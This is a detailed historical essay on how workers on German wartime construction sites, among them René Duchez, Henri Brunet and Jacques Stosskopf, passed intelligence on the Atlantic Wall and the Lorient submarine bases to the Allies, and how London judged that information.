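# Workers on German wartime construction sites as sources of intelligence

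## Who built the sites, and what a worker could see

Between 1940 and 1944 Germany fortified the coasts of occupied Europe, built bomb-proof submarine bases and, from 1943, prepared launching sites in northern France for three new weapons: the V-1 flying bomb, the V-2 ballistic rocket and the V-3, a long-range gun with several chambers along its barrel. Foreigners, largely from occupied countries, did most of the physical work. Some of them told resistance groups what they had seen on the site or copied in the office. The groups sent this information to London, where intelligence staff also had intercepted radio traffic, interrogations of captured Germans and aerial photographs. This history also bears on AI governance, specifically on whether a project that an AI system plans and manages could stay secret while it still depends on human workers.

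How much a worker could report depended on what his job let him see, hear, copy or carry away. A labourer on a coastal battery could pace out a gun pit, estimate the thickness of a wall and count the lorries that brought cement. An electrician moved from room to room and learned where the current had to go. A draughtsman or site engineer might have the plan of the whole structure on his table. Getting the information off the site depended partly on where the worker slept, whom he met after work and who read his letters.

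### The Organisation Todt and its contractors

The Organisation Todt (OT), a German state construction organisation, ran most of this building. It carried out military works across occupied Europe, mostly through private firms. The engineer Fritz Todt, who had directed construction of the autobahns, formed it in 1938 while building the Westwall, a line of fortifications on Germany's western border. The historian Charles Dick points out in History Today's *The Trial of Organisation Todt* that no decree announced its founding and that German law set out its functions only in 1943. When Todt died in an air crash in February 1942, Hitler gave his posts to the architect Albert Speer.

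The OT's main task in the west was the Atlantic Wall, a chain of bunkers, gun batteries and obstacles against an Allied landing. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, work on a 1,600-mile line from the Netherlands to the Spanish border began in the summer of 1942 and was due to finish in May 1943. Building materials ran short, and only a small section was finished when the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) describes the Wall as the main construction project of the French economy from 1942 on. German works accounted for about half the turnover of the French construction industry in 1942 and 80 per cent in the first half of 1944.

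Germany could not have done this with Germans alone. Its men of working age were at the front or in the arms factories, and the OT was building at the same time from Arctic Norway to Ukraine. *Polish civilian forced labourers and prisoners of war in the Organization Todt* (Denkiewicz-Szczepaniak, 2021) cites OT files of April 1942 on three German firms at work in the west, which show how few Germans a firm could have. Kallenbach had 589 foreigners in a workforce of 627, Sager und Woerner had 331 in 347, and Brandt had 394 in 409, which left only fifteen Germans. These are three firms out of several hundred, so they are weak evidence of the average.

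Private contractors did the building. Lemmes counts at least 500 German firms working for the OT in France and at least as many French ones, along with some from Belgium and the Netherlands. Most often the OT gave the contract to a German firm, which handed parts of the job to French subcontractors. Until late 1943 the OT seldom dealt with French firms directly, and Lemmes gives security as one of the reasons. This gave less protection than it might seem, because a subcontractor pouring a wall had to know its dimensions and his foremen had to walk the site. Direct contracts with French firms became more common as the German firms ran out of capacity.

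German control was also very loose in practice, in Lemmes's judgement, because the OT lacked staff. French firms could therefore work slowly, divert material to French sites, shelter men who were evading labour service and pass information to the resistance. Some firms founded during the occupation had no machines or building skills. They recruited men and rented them out to the OT, and can hardly have vouched for them.

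Lemmes finds that outright resistance among firms was rare, and that when the head of a firm helped a network, he usually did so without involving the business. A businessman could also resist while working for the Germans. Jacques Foccart, later a close confidant of General de Gaulle, was still doing business with the OT when he started to organise a resistance network in the autumn of 1943.

### How many people, and from where

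Counts of the OT's workforce differ by date, by territory and by whom they include. Dick estimates that the OT had around 350,000 workers before the war, all German, and 1.5 million during it, fewer than a quarter of them German. *Todt Organization (TO)*, a page on D-Day Overlord, a website about the Normandy landings, gives 1,750,000 German workers before 1940. Dick's pre-war figure is more credible because he has written a book on the OT, and because the higher figure would mean the organisation was larger when it was building one fortified line in Germany than when it was working all over Europe.

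The personal blog gershon-lehrer.be (2011) gives a total of about 1.36 million for late 1944, including 22,000 concentration-camp prisoners. The total is close to Dick's, but the prisoner figure looks low. Dick reports about 8,300 prisoners in the Mühldorf camps in Bavaria and 13,300 at the Riese complex in Silesia, and these were only two of many OT projects. Part of the gap may be due to different counting methods, since a camp's total over its whole existence is higher than the number present on any one day.

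Where the OT's workers were concentrated changed as the war went on. In the Soviet Union it had some 400,000 workers after an expansion at the start of summer 1942, and 800,000 for short periods. By September 1944, with the German armies in retreat, it had more than 835,000 inside the Reich. During the war the Germans deported more than 116,000 foreign labourers to Norway, mostly for OT projects, and more than 18,000 of them died there. All these figures come from Dick.

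The OT's workers in France are harder to count. The German Bundesarchiv (federal archive) gives about 845,000 Frenchmen working inside France in the spring of 1942 for the OT, the German armed forces and the arms industry together. The figure doesn't separate out the OT's share, so it is only an upper limit on the OT's French workers there at that date. Lemmes, in *Working in Hitler's Europe*, a later book on the OT in France and Italy, puts forced labour in the hundreds of thousands. Gaida (2023), in *Camps de travail sous Vichy*, describes the physical extent of the system as about a hundred OT camps, five submarine bases and 8,000 bunkers.

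### Who could go home, write letters or read a drawing

The OT's workers ranged from salaried engineers to prisoners under armed guard. Between the two were conscripted workers, civilians compelled by law or force to work for the Germans. Each group's usual position was roughly as follows, though practice varied from site to site.

| Worker | Home at night? | Letters | Drawings | Change of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
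| Contractor's own staff | Yes, if local | Ordinary post | Engineers, draughtsmen and foremen | Within limits; barred for permanent staff of German firms |
| Volunteer | If local, otherwise a camp or lodgings | Ordinary post | Rarely | Seldom before his contract ended |
| French or Belgian conscript | If the site was near, otherwise a camp | Post open to censorship | Rarely | No |
| Polish labourer sent by the OT | No | Post open to censorship | Rarely; a few held office posts | No |
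| Prisoner of war | No, guarded camp | Censored; Soviet prisoners usually had none | No | No |
| Jewish forced labourer | No, closed camp | Censored or smuggled | No | No |
| Concentration-camp prisoner | No, guarded camp | Hardly any | Rarely | No |

The workers in the upper rows were the useful ones for a spy network. A French foreman or carpenter who lived at home was out of German sight every evening, so nobody had to smuggle anything to or from him.

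The line between volunteer and conscript blurred as the war went on. At first the Germans in France relied mainly on paid volunteers, although the Bundesarchiv notes that they soon also forced many men into the OT by violence and set them to work in northern France. From September 1942, according to the French labour ministry, labour inspectors had to run the *Relève*, an exchange of one French prisoner of war for three skilled workers sent to Germany. The *Service du travail obligatoire*, or STO, followed in February 1943 and conscripted whole age groups. A job on an OT site protected a man from being sent to Germany, and Lemmes reports that many young Frenchmen sought one for that reason. The OT thus took on men who had come mainly to stay near home and had no reason to be loyal to it. Some "volunteers" had even less say. The International Institute of Social History's *Defensive Work*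 reports that several thousand Algerians signed up at the German consulate in Algiers for work in the Reich, and that many of them ended up on OT projects in France instead.

Denkiewicz-Szczepaniak describes the position of Polish labourers in Norway and Finland. In 1941 and 1942 German contractors mostly brought their own men, whose papers forbade them to seek another employer. From the autumn of 1942 German employment offices summoned Poles by written order and sent them to whichever firm needed them. Each man wore an identification number round his neck, as German soldiers did. She found only 52 volunteers in the Polish territories that Germany had annexed. A Pole from those territories who spoke German and had German professional training could rise to an administrative post in a construction firm, where he would have seen far more than a French manual labourer. Her evidence concerns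 Scandinavia, but three of the firms she names also worked in the west, so similar rules probably applied there, at least to their permanent staff.

Soviet prisoners of war, interned Spaniards and Jews worked beside the French on the Atlantic sites, according to extracts from a paper by Peter Gaida in Archives départementales d'Indre-et-Loire's *Le Service du travail obligatoire (STO)*. Concentration-camp prisoners came late to the Atlantic Wall. In February 1944 Speer wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that a camp and guards were ready for 6,500 of them, because France and the rest of the occupied west could no longer supply enough labour. The motive there was the labour shortage, while at the Peenemünde and Mittelwerk rocket works secrecy was also a reason for using prisoners.

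Even closed camps had gaps, and the clearest example is the camps that held Jewish men whom the Germans took from Belgium in 1942. Between 13 June and 12 September, nine trains, six of them from Antwerp, carried more than 2,250 men to northern France to work for the OT. They went to Les Mazures in the Ardennes or to camps such as Dannes, Camiers, Saint-Omer and Calais, and built roads, bunkers and electrical installations for the Atlantic Wall. The total is a minimum. According to the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), a Belgian government list of 1978 has 2,252 names. Researchers at Kazerne Dossin, an institute that documents the deportations from Belgium, identified 1,553 Antwerp men from the list, then raised that number to 1,625 using payrolls, correspondence and testimony.

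These men lived in camps and wrote under censorship, but they worked beside people who did not. One of them, Mozes Sand, kept a secret diary, and the researchers used it and similar papers to reconstruct several ways the men got round the censor. Non-Jewish workers whom they met on the building sites posted letters and parcels for them, and some visited their families in Antwerp. Relatives occasionally reached the camps in secret. These routes carried family news, as far as EHRI describes them. The same people could have carried a sketch of a bunker at the same risk, but there was little time for this, because in October 1942 the Germans deported most of the men straight from the camps to Auschwitz-Birkenau, including 1,097 of the 1,625 from Antwerp. Another 114 of the Antwerp men had escaped from the camps and stayed free.

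### From the building site to London

An observation passed through several people before it reached London. The worker memorised a detail, made a sketch at home or copied a document. He gave it to somebody he trusted, perhaps a workmate or a neighbour, who knew a member of a network. A network was an organised group that collected intelligence in occupied territory and sent it to London. Sometimes the network placed its own man on the site instead. D-Day Overlord states that members of the resistance took jobs as OT workers to survey German positions, though it names no one.

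Networks combined such scraps of information from many people into reports, and the larger networks had enough members to do this. Bell (2014), in *Wissen ist menschlich*, a German doctoral thesis on human sources in the British war effort, puts the French network Alliance at more than 2,000 people at its height. F2, a network in France under Polish direction, had 210 French members and only 40 Poles at the end of 1941, and more than 2,500 members by 1944. A worker knew his contact but seldom knew how large the network was or how it used his information. German counter-espionage could break the chain of contacts wherever two people had to meet.

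The information then had to reach Britain. Radio was quick but suited short messages, such as a map reference. A set of plans had to go by courier, often over a long and roundabout route. For the Belgian network Service Clarence, the British set up a link between a transmitter on the ground and a receiver in an aircraft overhead. They also dropped carrier pigeons through a service called Columba, which sent out 16,554 birds during the war. About one in ten (1,722) came back. Columba's staff could establish the origin of 843 messages, and rated 315 messages as good and 112 as excellent. D-Day Overlord's claim that OT workers sent their surveys to England by pigeon is therefore plausible, though it cites no named case. A few workers brought their knowledge in person. Some 33,000 people passed through the London Reception Centre, where officers screened refugees from occupied Europe for German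 agents and collected military information.

In London the reports reached either the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) or the secret service of de Gaulle's Free French, which shared intelligence with the British. Polish networks reported through their own government in exile, which had agreed to give the SIS everything except material on Poland's internal affairs. Between August 1940 and December 1944 the British received 71,314 reports from the Poles, and Bell writes that 28,410 of them contained intelligence. In a British assessment, a quarter were extremely useful, 60 per cent very useful and one per cent worthless. These totals cover every subject and much of the world, so they do not show how much came from building workers.

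An officer who received such a report had to decide how far to believe it. British intelligence graded reports with a letter for the source and a number for the content, and Bell prints the version of the scale in force in April 1944. A meant that the source was completely reliable, B usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable, E unreliable and F of unknown reliability. A 1 meant that other reports confirmed the content, 2 that it was probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable, while 0 meant that nobody could judge it.

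A labourer's account of a new gun position, forwarded by a trusted network, might start as B3. If a second source reported the same guns, the number could improve to 1 while the letter stayed the same. The source and the information were graded separately because a good source could be wrong and a doubtful one right. But neither grade recorded how much the original observer could understand. An honest labourer could measure a concrete block exactly and still be wrong about its purpose, and the officer in London, who had never met him, might have only the network's record to go by.

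The most direct check was photographic reconnaissance from the air. British specialists interpreted the pictures at Medmenham, west of London. They could locate a site, measure it and, by comparing pictures from different days, see how fast it was growing. They could not see under a finished roof or tell from fresh concrete what would be built on it. A worker or a drawing could supply some of that information.

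R. V. Jones, the physicist who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, was among those who worked with both reports and photographs. He had access to the latest agents' reports and to deciphered German messages, and he had good contacts at Medmenham. Photographic aircraft recorded only the ground along their routes, so someone had to decide where to send them. Bell concludes that in the search for the V-weapons, reports from human sources did much to make that decision possible by giving the British grounds to direct reconnaissance flights towards the new threat.

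## Caen, 1942: the decorator and the map of the coastal defences

René Duchez was a painting and decorating contractor in Caen who never worked on bunker construction. In May 1942, while working in a German office in the town, he took a plan of the coastal defences of Normandy. The theft became one of the best-known episodes of the French resistance. The evidence comes mostly from resisters who told the story after the war, and the accounts differ on where he took the plan and why.

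Duchez had belonged to the resistance since the autumn of 1940, when René Vauclin, a roofer he worked with, brought him into a small group. According to Theatrum Belli's *In memoriam*, a short biography, the group joined the Organisation civile et militaire, a national resistance movement, and its intelligence network, Centurie, in the spring of 1942. Duchez, assisted by his wife Odette, was head of intelligence on the regional staff, so he knew what London wanted, which an ordinary painter might not have known.

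His trade also suited a scheme that André Dewavrin, the head of de Gaulle's secret service, had worked out in London in 1940. According to Collier's *Ten Thousand Eyes*, a popular history finished in 1957, Dewavrin reasoned that agents sent from England would have to know a district as well as the people who had never left it. In Dewavrin's view, a road-mender or a railway shunter already lived there, had a reason to be where he was, and needed only to be taught what to look for.

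### From the office to the biscuit tin

In the usual account, Duchez applied for a decorating job at a German headquarters and went in to show wallpaper samples. He got hold of a plan of the coast there and hid it behind a mirror, so he could walk out with nothing on him. He came back later, saying he had to get on with the painting, and took the plan away. AASSDN's *1944 : René Duchez dérobe des plans du Mur de l'Atlantique* (2024), a notice by an association of French secret service veterans, dates the theft to 8 May 1942.

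The plan went to Paris, to Gilbert Renault, known as Colonel Rémy, who ran the Free French network Confrérie Notre-Dame. Histomag'44, a magazine written by volunteers, recounts what happened next, drawing on Renault's memoirs. On 30 May the plan was still in his cellar, though Marcel Girard, the head of Centurie in the region, believed it had long since reached London. An attempt to send it out by sea had failed. The Gestapo, the German secret police, now had Renault's description, and over the next two weeks arrested several of his people and questioned his sisters.

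On 12 June Renault took the night train to Brittany. He sent the plan as registered luggage and shared a compartment with a German officer. A second suitcase, containing the radio he needed to ask London for a boat, went missing. His helpers recovered it at Lorient, the operator contacted London, and the Admiralty agreed to send a trawler to a point off the coast. On the morning of 17 June Renault, his wife, their four children and another agent hid in the lockers and hold of a lobster boat as it passed the German inspection post at Port-Manech. The Germans boarded about every second boat but did not search this one. That afternoon Renault handed the plan, in a biscuit tin, to the trawler, which reached British waters on Friday 19 June, six weeks after the theft.

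Renault made this journey himself, so his account of it is first-hand. The dialogue in the magazine's version is weak evidence, but the weekdays match the 1942 calendar and the order of events makes sense. He knew about the scene in the German office only from what others told him.

### Which office, and when London asked

| Point in dispute | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Where Duchez took the plan | The office of the OT commander in Caen (Histomag'44) | He worked at the Kommandantur, the local military headquarters, and robbed the Gestapo (AASSDN, Theatrum Belli) |
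| When London asked for such information | Before the theft: de Gaulle had already sent Renault to watch the coast (Histomag'44) | After the Dieppe raid of August 1942 (popular accounts) |
| What stretch of coast it showed | Cherbourg to Honfleur (AASSDN) | The Cotentin peninsula (popular accounts) |

The decorator most likely took the map from the OT office. The OT was building the defences and needed a plan of them for its daily work, whereas the secret police had little use for one. The Kommandantur may still have been involved, since a town headquarters could have hired a decorator who then worked in other German buildings. The two notices that mention the Gestapo are worded so similarly that they probably share a source, and one of them gives the year as 1944 in its title but 1942 in its text. None of the three accounts in the table cites a German record of the loss, so the case for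 the OT office rests on plausibility.

A request made after the Dieppe raid cannot have led to the theft, because the plan was in Britain two months before the raid. London may well have asked for more intelligence once Dieppe had failed, and people retelling the story later could have moved that request to the beginning.

### The print shop

Duchez had only one chance, which he took, but Henri Brunet, another man in Caen, had German plans on his premises for more than a year and a half. Brunet had run a cardboard-packaging business in Paris, left the army in poor health and moved back to his native town, where he opened a small workshop for copying plans. A German staff officer soon visited and told him that the army would requisition the shop unless he did its work.

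*Des copies des plans de la Wehrmacht détournées par un homme tranquille* (AASSDN, 2023) gives the fullest account, drawing on the German file for Brunet's trial as reported in a French general's 1963 newspaper article. In April 1941 Brunet agreed to supply Louis Esparre, a civil engineer who worked for the French air intelligence service. In two months he gave Esparre about fifteen reproductions, including two plans of the ground structure along the coast and four or five of the Normandy fortifications. He later supplied plans of ammunition dumps, the port of Trouville and the Cherbourg arsenal. He also passed on the telephone network and the list of cover names of the 716th Infantry Division, which was still on the Calvados coast on D-Day.

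The Germans had posted two non-commissioned officers in the workshop to prevent unauthorised copying, but they never checked how many copies the machine made. They wrote letters, read newspapers and wandered into the other rooms, and Brunet told the court that they sometimes fell asleep or left. Once a fortnight he took the extra copies to Paris by train. The police searched luggage and clothing, so he carried the copies under his arm, rolled in newspaper, and was never caught with them.

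A copying shop gave steadier access than a theft. When Brunet ran off an extra print, the German officer still left with everything he had brought, so nobody had cause to look for a missing document. Drawings of V-1 sites got out in a similar way in 1943. When the Germans revised a plan, the new version might come to Brunet as well. But Duchez had taken an original. If its owner had noticed, the Germans could have altered whatever they had not yet built, although in Renault's story there was still no sign of an alarm three weeks later.

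But Brunet's access also gave the Germans many chances to catch him. In February 1942 they found that he had twice tried to keep a copy. He apologised and they let him go, and a month later three German officers reported nothing unusual about his work. Later that year the Gestapo searched the shop and found nothing, and Brunet acted offended and demanded stricter supervision. In October a sketch dated the first of that month turned up in the hands of Allied intelligence. A major from the counter-espionage headquarters in Paris came to Caen, and the division began to require permission for every job it gave Brunet. On 20 October he made a copy without permission. The Germans then bought their own copying machine, which would have ended the leak even without an arrest.

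A Gestapo agent called Rocher, who claimed to be a police inspector working for de Gaulle, exposed the network. He had offered a faster route to England for the documents, and he kept duplicates as evidence. The Germans arrested Brunet on 11 November 1942 and tried nine people in May 1943. The court sentenced six to death, and a firing squad shot Brunet on 20 September 1943. His judges noted that he had handled 4,000 German army plans without anyone instructing him about espionage, and they blamed the carelessness of their own military authorities.

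The figure of 4,000 refers to what Brunet could have copied. He certainly passed on far fewer, though probably more than the trial file lists, because the accused had good reason to admit to as little as possible. According to a panel by pupils of the École Henri Brunet, the Caen school named after him, his plans covered the whole coast from Dunkirk to Cherbourg, but the places named in the trial file are all in Normandy.

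### What the map was worth

Collier's foreword quotes General Omar Bradley, who commanded the US First Army on D-Day, on the capture of the "blue print" of the Atlantic Wall. Bradley called it "an incredible and brilliant feat" and credited it with the success of the landings and their minimal losses. Collier does not say when or where Bradley said this. Renault went further and claimed that the theft had helped the Allies choose Normandy.

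In popular accounts, the plan showed guns, shelters, dummy minefields, beach barriers and underwater obstacles. This is hard to believe for May 1942, because the Germans put most of the obstacles on the Normandy beaches in early 1944, after Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had become inspector of the Wall. The story probably includes details from later reports. Some positions existed when Duchez took the plan, but the main building campaign was just starting, so a plan of the whole coast must have shown mostly what the Germans meant to build.

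The battery at Crisbecq, 11 kilometres from what became Utah Beach, shows how such a plan could go out of date. An article in the same issue of Histomag'44 gives its building history. Work began in the summer of 1941 with six open emplacements for French 155 mm guns. The OT built a command post in 1942, and shelters and ammunition bunkers followed in 1943. Then Rommel transferred the battery from the army to the navy and ordered 210 mm guns with a range of 33 kilometres, to stand in casemates with walls and roofs 3.5 metres thick. The builders finished the first casemate on 31 March 1944 and the second on 15 April. On D-Day the third was incomplete and the fourth was only an excavation, so one of the three guns in place stood in the open.

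If Duchez's plan included Crisbecq, by June 1944 it was still right about the location but wrong about almost everything else, including the calibre, the number of guns and the protection. Crisbecq is an extreme case because Rommel singled it out for rebuilding, and smaller positions may have changed less. The British could still check later aerial photographs against an outdated plan to see which works the Germans had carried out and which they had dropped.

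Accounts of the intelligence behind the landings spread the credit much more widely than Bradley did. In March 1942, two months before the theft, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin took charge of a small section at General Headquarters in London that assembled intelligence for an invasion. Thomas Nagel describes the appointment in his London Review of Books review of M. W. Rowe's biography of Austin. The blog Liberal England (2024), which quotes the review, says that the intelligence Austin assembled made the landings possible, which is close to what Bradley said about a single map. D-Day Overlord's *French resistance in Normandy* reports that William Donovan, the head of the American secret service OSS, attributed 80 per cent of the useful information during the landings to the French resistance. The same page also mentions millions of aerial photographs and says that the resistance's exact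 effect cannot be quantified.

Bradley's praise is therefore better read as a tribute to an ally than as an assessment. It is also hard to reconcile with Omaha Beach, where his own army lost more than 2,000 men in a day. Renault's claim about the choice of Normandy is even weaker. The planners settled on Normandy in 1943, and they had to consider fighter range, the beaches and the ports as well as the defences. They could not learn from a plan of one coast that another was more strongly held. The evidence supports describing the map as a rare find in 1942 and one source among many by 1944.

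### Correcting the map

A plan from 1942 would be useful in 1944 only if someone kept it up to date. Girard spent much of his time travelling by train to appoint a head for each coastal district, and each head then recruited his own friends. Duchez's agents sent him reports to pass on to London. By one count, the Caen group, which had about forty members, sent more than 3,000 documents on the Atlantic Wall.

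Some of this information came from resisters who had taken jobs on the building sites. According to D-Day Overlord, intelligence officers in England analysed and updated the plans these resisters drew. The OT hired one of them, Henri Dobert, to work on the Wall around Houlgate and Cabourg, east of Caen, and he reported on construction, positions and troop movements. The Gestapo caught him, and the Germans shot him near Rouen on 9 December 1943.

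Workers could report the changes that made the first plan out of date. At a site like Crisbecq, a labourer would have seen the new casemates being built beside the old emplacements. He could have measured the opening for the gun, 5.5 metres wide and 2.7 metres high, and noted which way it faced.

The reports continued although the network was losing people, many to a German counter-espionage service based in Arras. In November 1943 the Gestapo arrested Odette Duchez, and the Germans later deported her to the Ravensbrück concentration camp. Her husband handed his work over to Roger Dechambre and went into hiding. The following spring resisters told London that the 352nd Infantry Division had arrived in Calvados in mid-March. This information did not reach most of the Americans who landed at Omaha in June, and they still expected to meet only the weaker 716th.

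## Lorient, 1940–1944: the engineer at the submarine base

Jacques Stosskopf, a French naval engineer, watched the submarines come and go at Lorient, on the south coast of Brittany, from the autumn of 1940 until the Germans arrested him in February 1944. Submarine bases had to be watched continuously because the boats kept moving, whereas one good plan of a fixed gun battery could be useful for months.

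There is better evidence for Stosskopf's case than for the theft at Caen. *Jacques Camille Louis Stosskopf*, which his children Meysembourg-Stosskopf and Stosskopf compiled, brings together studies by two naval archivists, Geneviève Beauchesne and René Estienne, and the memories of men who worked for him. It also reproduces some of his notes. In 1946 his son found an envelope in a piece of furniture the family had left at their former lodgings in Rosporden. It held about thirty documents on the submarines at Lorient in 1941 and 1942, most in Stosskopf's handwriting.

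### The dockyard and the bunkers

Karl Dönitz, the commander of German submarines, visited Lorient on 23 June 1940, two days after German troops arrived. On 7 July U-30 became the first submarine to take on supplies there. Boats based in Brittany no longer had to sail round Scotland to reach the Atlantic. At Lorient the Germans also gained a naval dockyard with dry docks, workshops and about 4,000 French workers.

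German crews did most of the work on the submarines themselves. The Germans tried using French teams for external repairs, but the yard's director, Antoine, insisted on a French engineer to lead them, and the Germans soon dropped the idea. They still needed the yard's floating cranes to lift out periscopes and load equipment, its workshops to make locks and screws for the boats and clean their compressed-air bottles, and its boilers to supply distilled water for their batteries. Antoine also got the Germans to accept that French workers would take orders only from French supervisors. This limited what the Germans could get from the yard, and it gave French engineers a reason to be on the quays every day.

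The OT meanwhile built bunkers at Keroman, near the fishing port. Henry Giraud, a young engineer who worked for Stosskopf, described Keroman I and II as two blocks facing each other, with dry pens under five metres of concrete. A slipway, an inclined track with a trolley, carried the submarines up out of the sea. According to La Flore, a submarine museum in Lorient, the Germans adapted the design of an existing slipway in the port, which could hold six vessels out of the water at once. They started both blocks around the beginning of 1941 and finished them that year. Keroman III, about 170 metres long, sheltered submarines afloat. Beauchesne dates its completion to early 1944, though other accounts give 1943.

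Giraud remembered thousands of OT workers of many nationalities. Beauchesne compared the site to an anthill and noted that many of the men were forced to work there.

### Emblems, order forms and laundry marks

Stosskopf had come to the yard in October 1939 as head of new construction. His family was from Alsace and he spoke fluent German, but in the first weeks of the occupation he avoided the Germans. Commander Trautmann, a French naval intelligence officer at Vichy, the seat of the collaborating government, persuaded him to seek them out instead. Stosskopf became the yard's main go-between with the Germans and toured the docks every day, supposedly to check that his men were working.

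The submarine crews hid their boats' numbers but displayed emblems, such as a Cupid or four aces. Until mid-1942 they came home with pennants on the periscope for the ships they had sunk: white for a cargo ship, white with a red border for an auxiliary cruiser and red for a warship. Stosskopf noted a boat's emblem at the quay and then looked for its number in the office. German order forms often showed which boat a part was for, and he found more numbers on headed paper, parts and even laundry marks. With enough of these he could match an emblem to a number and a commander. French workers saw him going through the order forms and thought he was eager to help the Germans.

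Stosskopf recruited Giraud by April 1941 and another engineer, Labbens, that November. The two filled in a duplicated sheet with a box for each mooring, Labbens in the morning and Giraud in the afternoon, and left it in a drawer. Stosskopf copied the entries onto a large chart of every boat's movements each half-day. Marcel Melac, the foreman of a crane barge, identified boats and officers while his crew worked on the submarines.

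Once Stosskopf urgently needed the number of a new arrival. He sent Giraud to the German harbour master's office, where a wooden board listing the moorings would be on the right of the desk. But it was on the left, where Giraud couldn't read it. Giraud told the German a long story in terrible German until the man lost patience and stood up. Giraud then read the number from where the man had been sitting.

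Because of his cover, Stosskopf lost the respect of people at the yard. In the autumn of 1942 the Germans demanded workers for a shipyard at Wesermünde in Germany. In Estienne's account, Stosskopf bargained the number down from 498 to 246. But he also signed the men's volunteer forms for them, so that they would get the benefits due to volunteers. When the train left, people in the crowd shouted "Death to Stosskopf". He travelled with the workers and used the trip to collect information in Germany.

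### Under the concrete

While the submarines lay in open docks, aircraft could photograph them too. From the end of 1941 many of them went to Keroman, where aerial photographs showed only the roof. Chemins de mémoire's *Jacques Stosskopf*, a French government biography, lists Stosskopf among the few Frenchmen who could still get in. He also sent others. One of his engineers entered at the end farthest from the office he was supposed to visit and asked for directions as he walked past the pens. He came back with a list of the submarines inside, including one that Stosskopf had lost track of but was sure had never left Lorient. Pôle Jean Moulin's *Jacques Stosskopf, Yves Rigoine de Fougerolles, et Emile Audran*, an article on Alliance in Brittany, dates a visit by Labbens to November 1941, when he found both blocks finished and five submarines under repair.

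Stosskopf reported damage to submarines and how long they would be out of action. He described the effects of a depth-charge attack on a submarine that had returned to port when the Allies thought they had sunk it. The Admiralty could use this to correct its count of losses and judge how well its weapons worked. He also reported that the Germans were equipping boats for long voyages in warm seas. Another engineer, Le Puth, learned that the Germans had asked the French chart service for several sets of Caribbean charts, and Antoine sent him to tell Stosskopf. The equipment and charts indicated where submarines were going next, which photographs of Lorient could not have shown.

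Until November 1942 Stosskopf delivered his information at Vichy, usually every two or three months. He carried almost nothing on paper. On his way through Paris he recited columns of figures to his sister, who checked them against tables. French intelligence officers passed his reports to the American embassy. The Admiralty could use news several weeks old to help count the submarine fleet and estimate how long boats stayed in port, but not to warn a convoy.

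In November 1942 the Germans occupied southern France and closed this route. Around the end of the year Stosskopf made contact with Joël Lemoigne, who ran Alliance's naval branch. Stosskopf's reports now went to Maurice Gillet, a shipbroker in Brest, whose radio operators could send them to England within hours. Stosskopf had reported to Vichy for more than half of his four years as a source, although Chemins de mémoire gives the impression that he recited his observations to Alliance throughout.

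Stosskopf's contribution is harder to judge because British codebreakers could read much of the submarines' radio traffic from the middle of 1941. They lost this access in February 1942 and regained it that December. An observer at Lorient was probably most valuable during those months, but Stosskopf still had only the slow route then.

Beauchesne reports that the British found Stosskopf's information "fairly interesting". After the war the American naval attaché in Paris wrote to Stosskopf's widow that hundreds of Allied ships owed him a debt, but a letter of condolence is weak evidence of how anyone used his reports. Estienne, who went through the French navy's files around 1990, concluded that nobody yet had a clear view of how the reports were used. The British intelligence files were still closed when Stosskopf's children published their book in 1999.

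### Building workers as informants

Stosskopf's known helpers at Lorient were mostly employees of the French navy. A second Alliance group there, under Émile Audran, had closer links with construction. Several of its members worked for the Travaux maritimes, the navy's building department, which was also building batteries for the German army. Audran was a specialist in reinforced concrete and reported on the OT's works. He recruited the director's secretary, two draughtsmen and an engineer with access to every site. A man on a dredger in front of the submarine base took photographs with a small camera Audran had given him. Raymonde Le Névé, who owned a photographic shop in Nantes, developed pictures of the building work at Lorient and Saint-Nazaire. Pôle Jean Moulin adds that Audran and Stosskopf apparently didn't know they belonged to the same network.

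Little is recorded about the labourers who poured the concrete at Keroman, and these accounts do not single out any of them as a source. Some may still have passed on information, since survivors remembered the members they had known and were unlikely to list a labourer who had once described a wall to a neighbour. René Premel was a labourer in the Brest dockyard, but he worked for Alliance as a radio operator. Both works concentrate on Lorient and Alliance, so they are a poor guide to what building workers reported from Brest or La Pallice.

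### Why the bunkers survived

The building site at Keroman was so large that the British could find it from the air, without a spy. Stosskopf had also brought some of the first designs for the submarine shelters to Vichy, apparently before July 1941, when work was still going on. Jean Famy, who ran the navy's inspection service at Saint-Nazaire, complained that the OT had built the bases unhindered for at least two years, in full view of the Allies.

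Historians usually explain this by the limits of the British bomber force. In 1941 it was small, flew mostly at night and had trouble hitting anything as compact as a building site. The British also had to divide their bombers between the submarine bases, targets in Germany and the German warships at Brest, and until January 1943 their government did not allow area bombing of French towns. This explanation fits Giraud's memories of the early raids on Lorient, when a few aircraft came, mostly by moonlight, and did limited damage. In 1941 and 1942 the British often laid mines instead of bombing.

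The Germans also built quickly, leaving less than a year to attack the first two blocks. These stood on dry land, so there was no temporary dam for a bomb to breach. A successful raid in 1941 would probably have delayed the work rather than ended it.

The heaviest raids came after the first bunkers had roofs. Between 14 January and 17 May 1943 Allied bombers reduced the town and the dockyard to ruins. They completely destroyed 4,095 buildings in Lorient and neighbouring Keryado, but the bunkers survived. A German engineer, questioned after the surrender, said that 28 submarines were attached to Lorient when he arrived on 11 February, and 30 to 32 until the end of March.

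He concluded that the bombing had made no difference to the submarine war. But the number of boats fell after March, and the raids affected the people who served the base. The dockyard's workforce fell for a time from 4,000 to 300 or 400, and the Germans could no longer house and feed the builders locally. Beauchesne thought this was one reason Keroman III took so long, though her argument is weaker if the block was ready in 1943.

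Stosskopf had also told the Allies how much the submarines depended on the yard's boilers for distilled water. After each raid the engineers were annoyed to find the power station still standing. On 5 January 1944 saboteurs blew up one of its boilers from inside. Beauchesne suspected a Belgian or French employee of a private contractor working in the building.

### Arrest and death

By then the Germans knew that information was leaking from Lorient, but they suspected one of their own engineers. They may have been partly right, since Pôle Jean Moulin lists an anti-Nazi German engineer among Stosskopf's sources. After the explosion they began to suspect Stosskopf as well.

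The greater danger came from Alliance. Chemins de mémoire's *The fall of the Alliance network* traces the German investigation to an arrest in Strasbourg in November 1942. The Gestapo caught Gillet in September 1943 and Lemoigne two months later. In the common version, a captured agent gave the Gestapo Stosskopf's name under torture. Pôle Jean Moulin reports instead that they found it on a list an agent was carrying, though both accounts could be true. When Le Puth warned him, Stosskopf refused to leave, because his group could not work without him and his flight might endanger its members.

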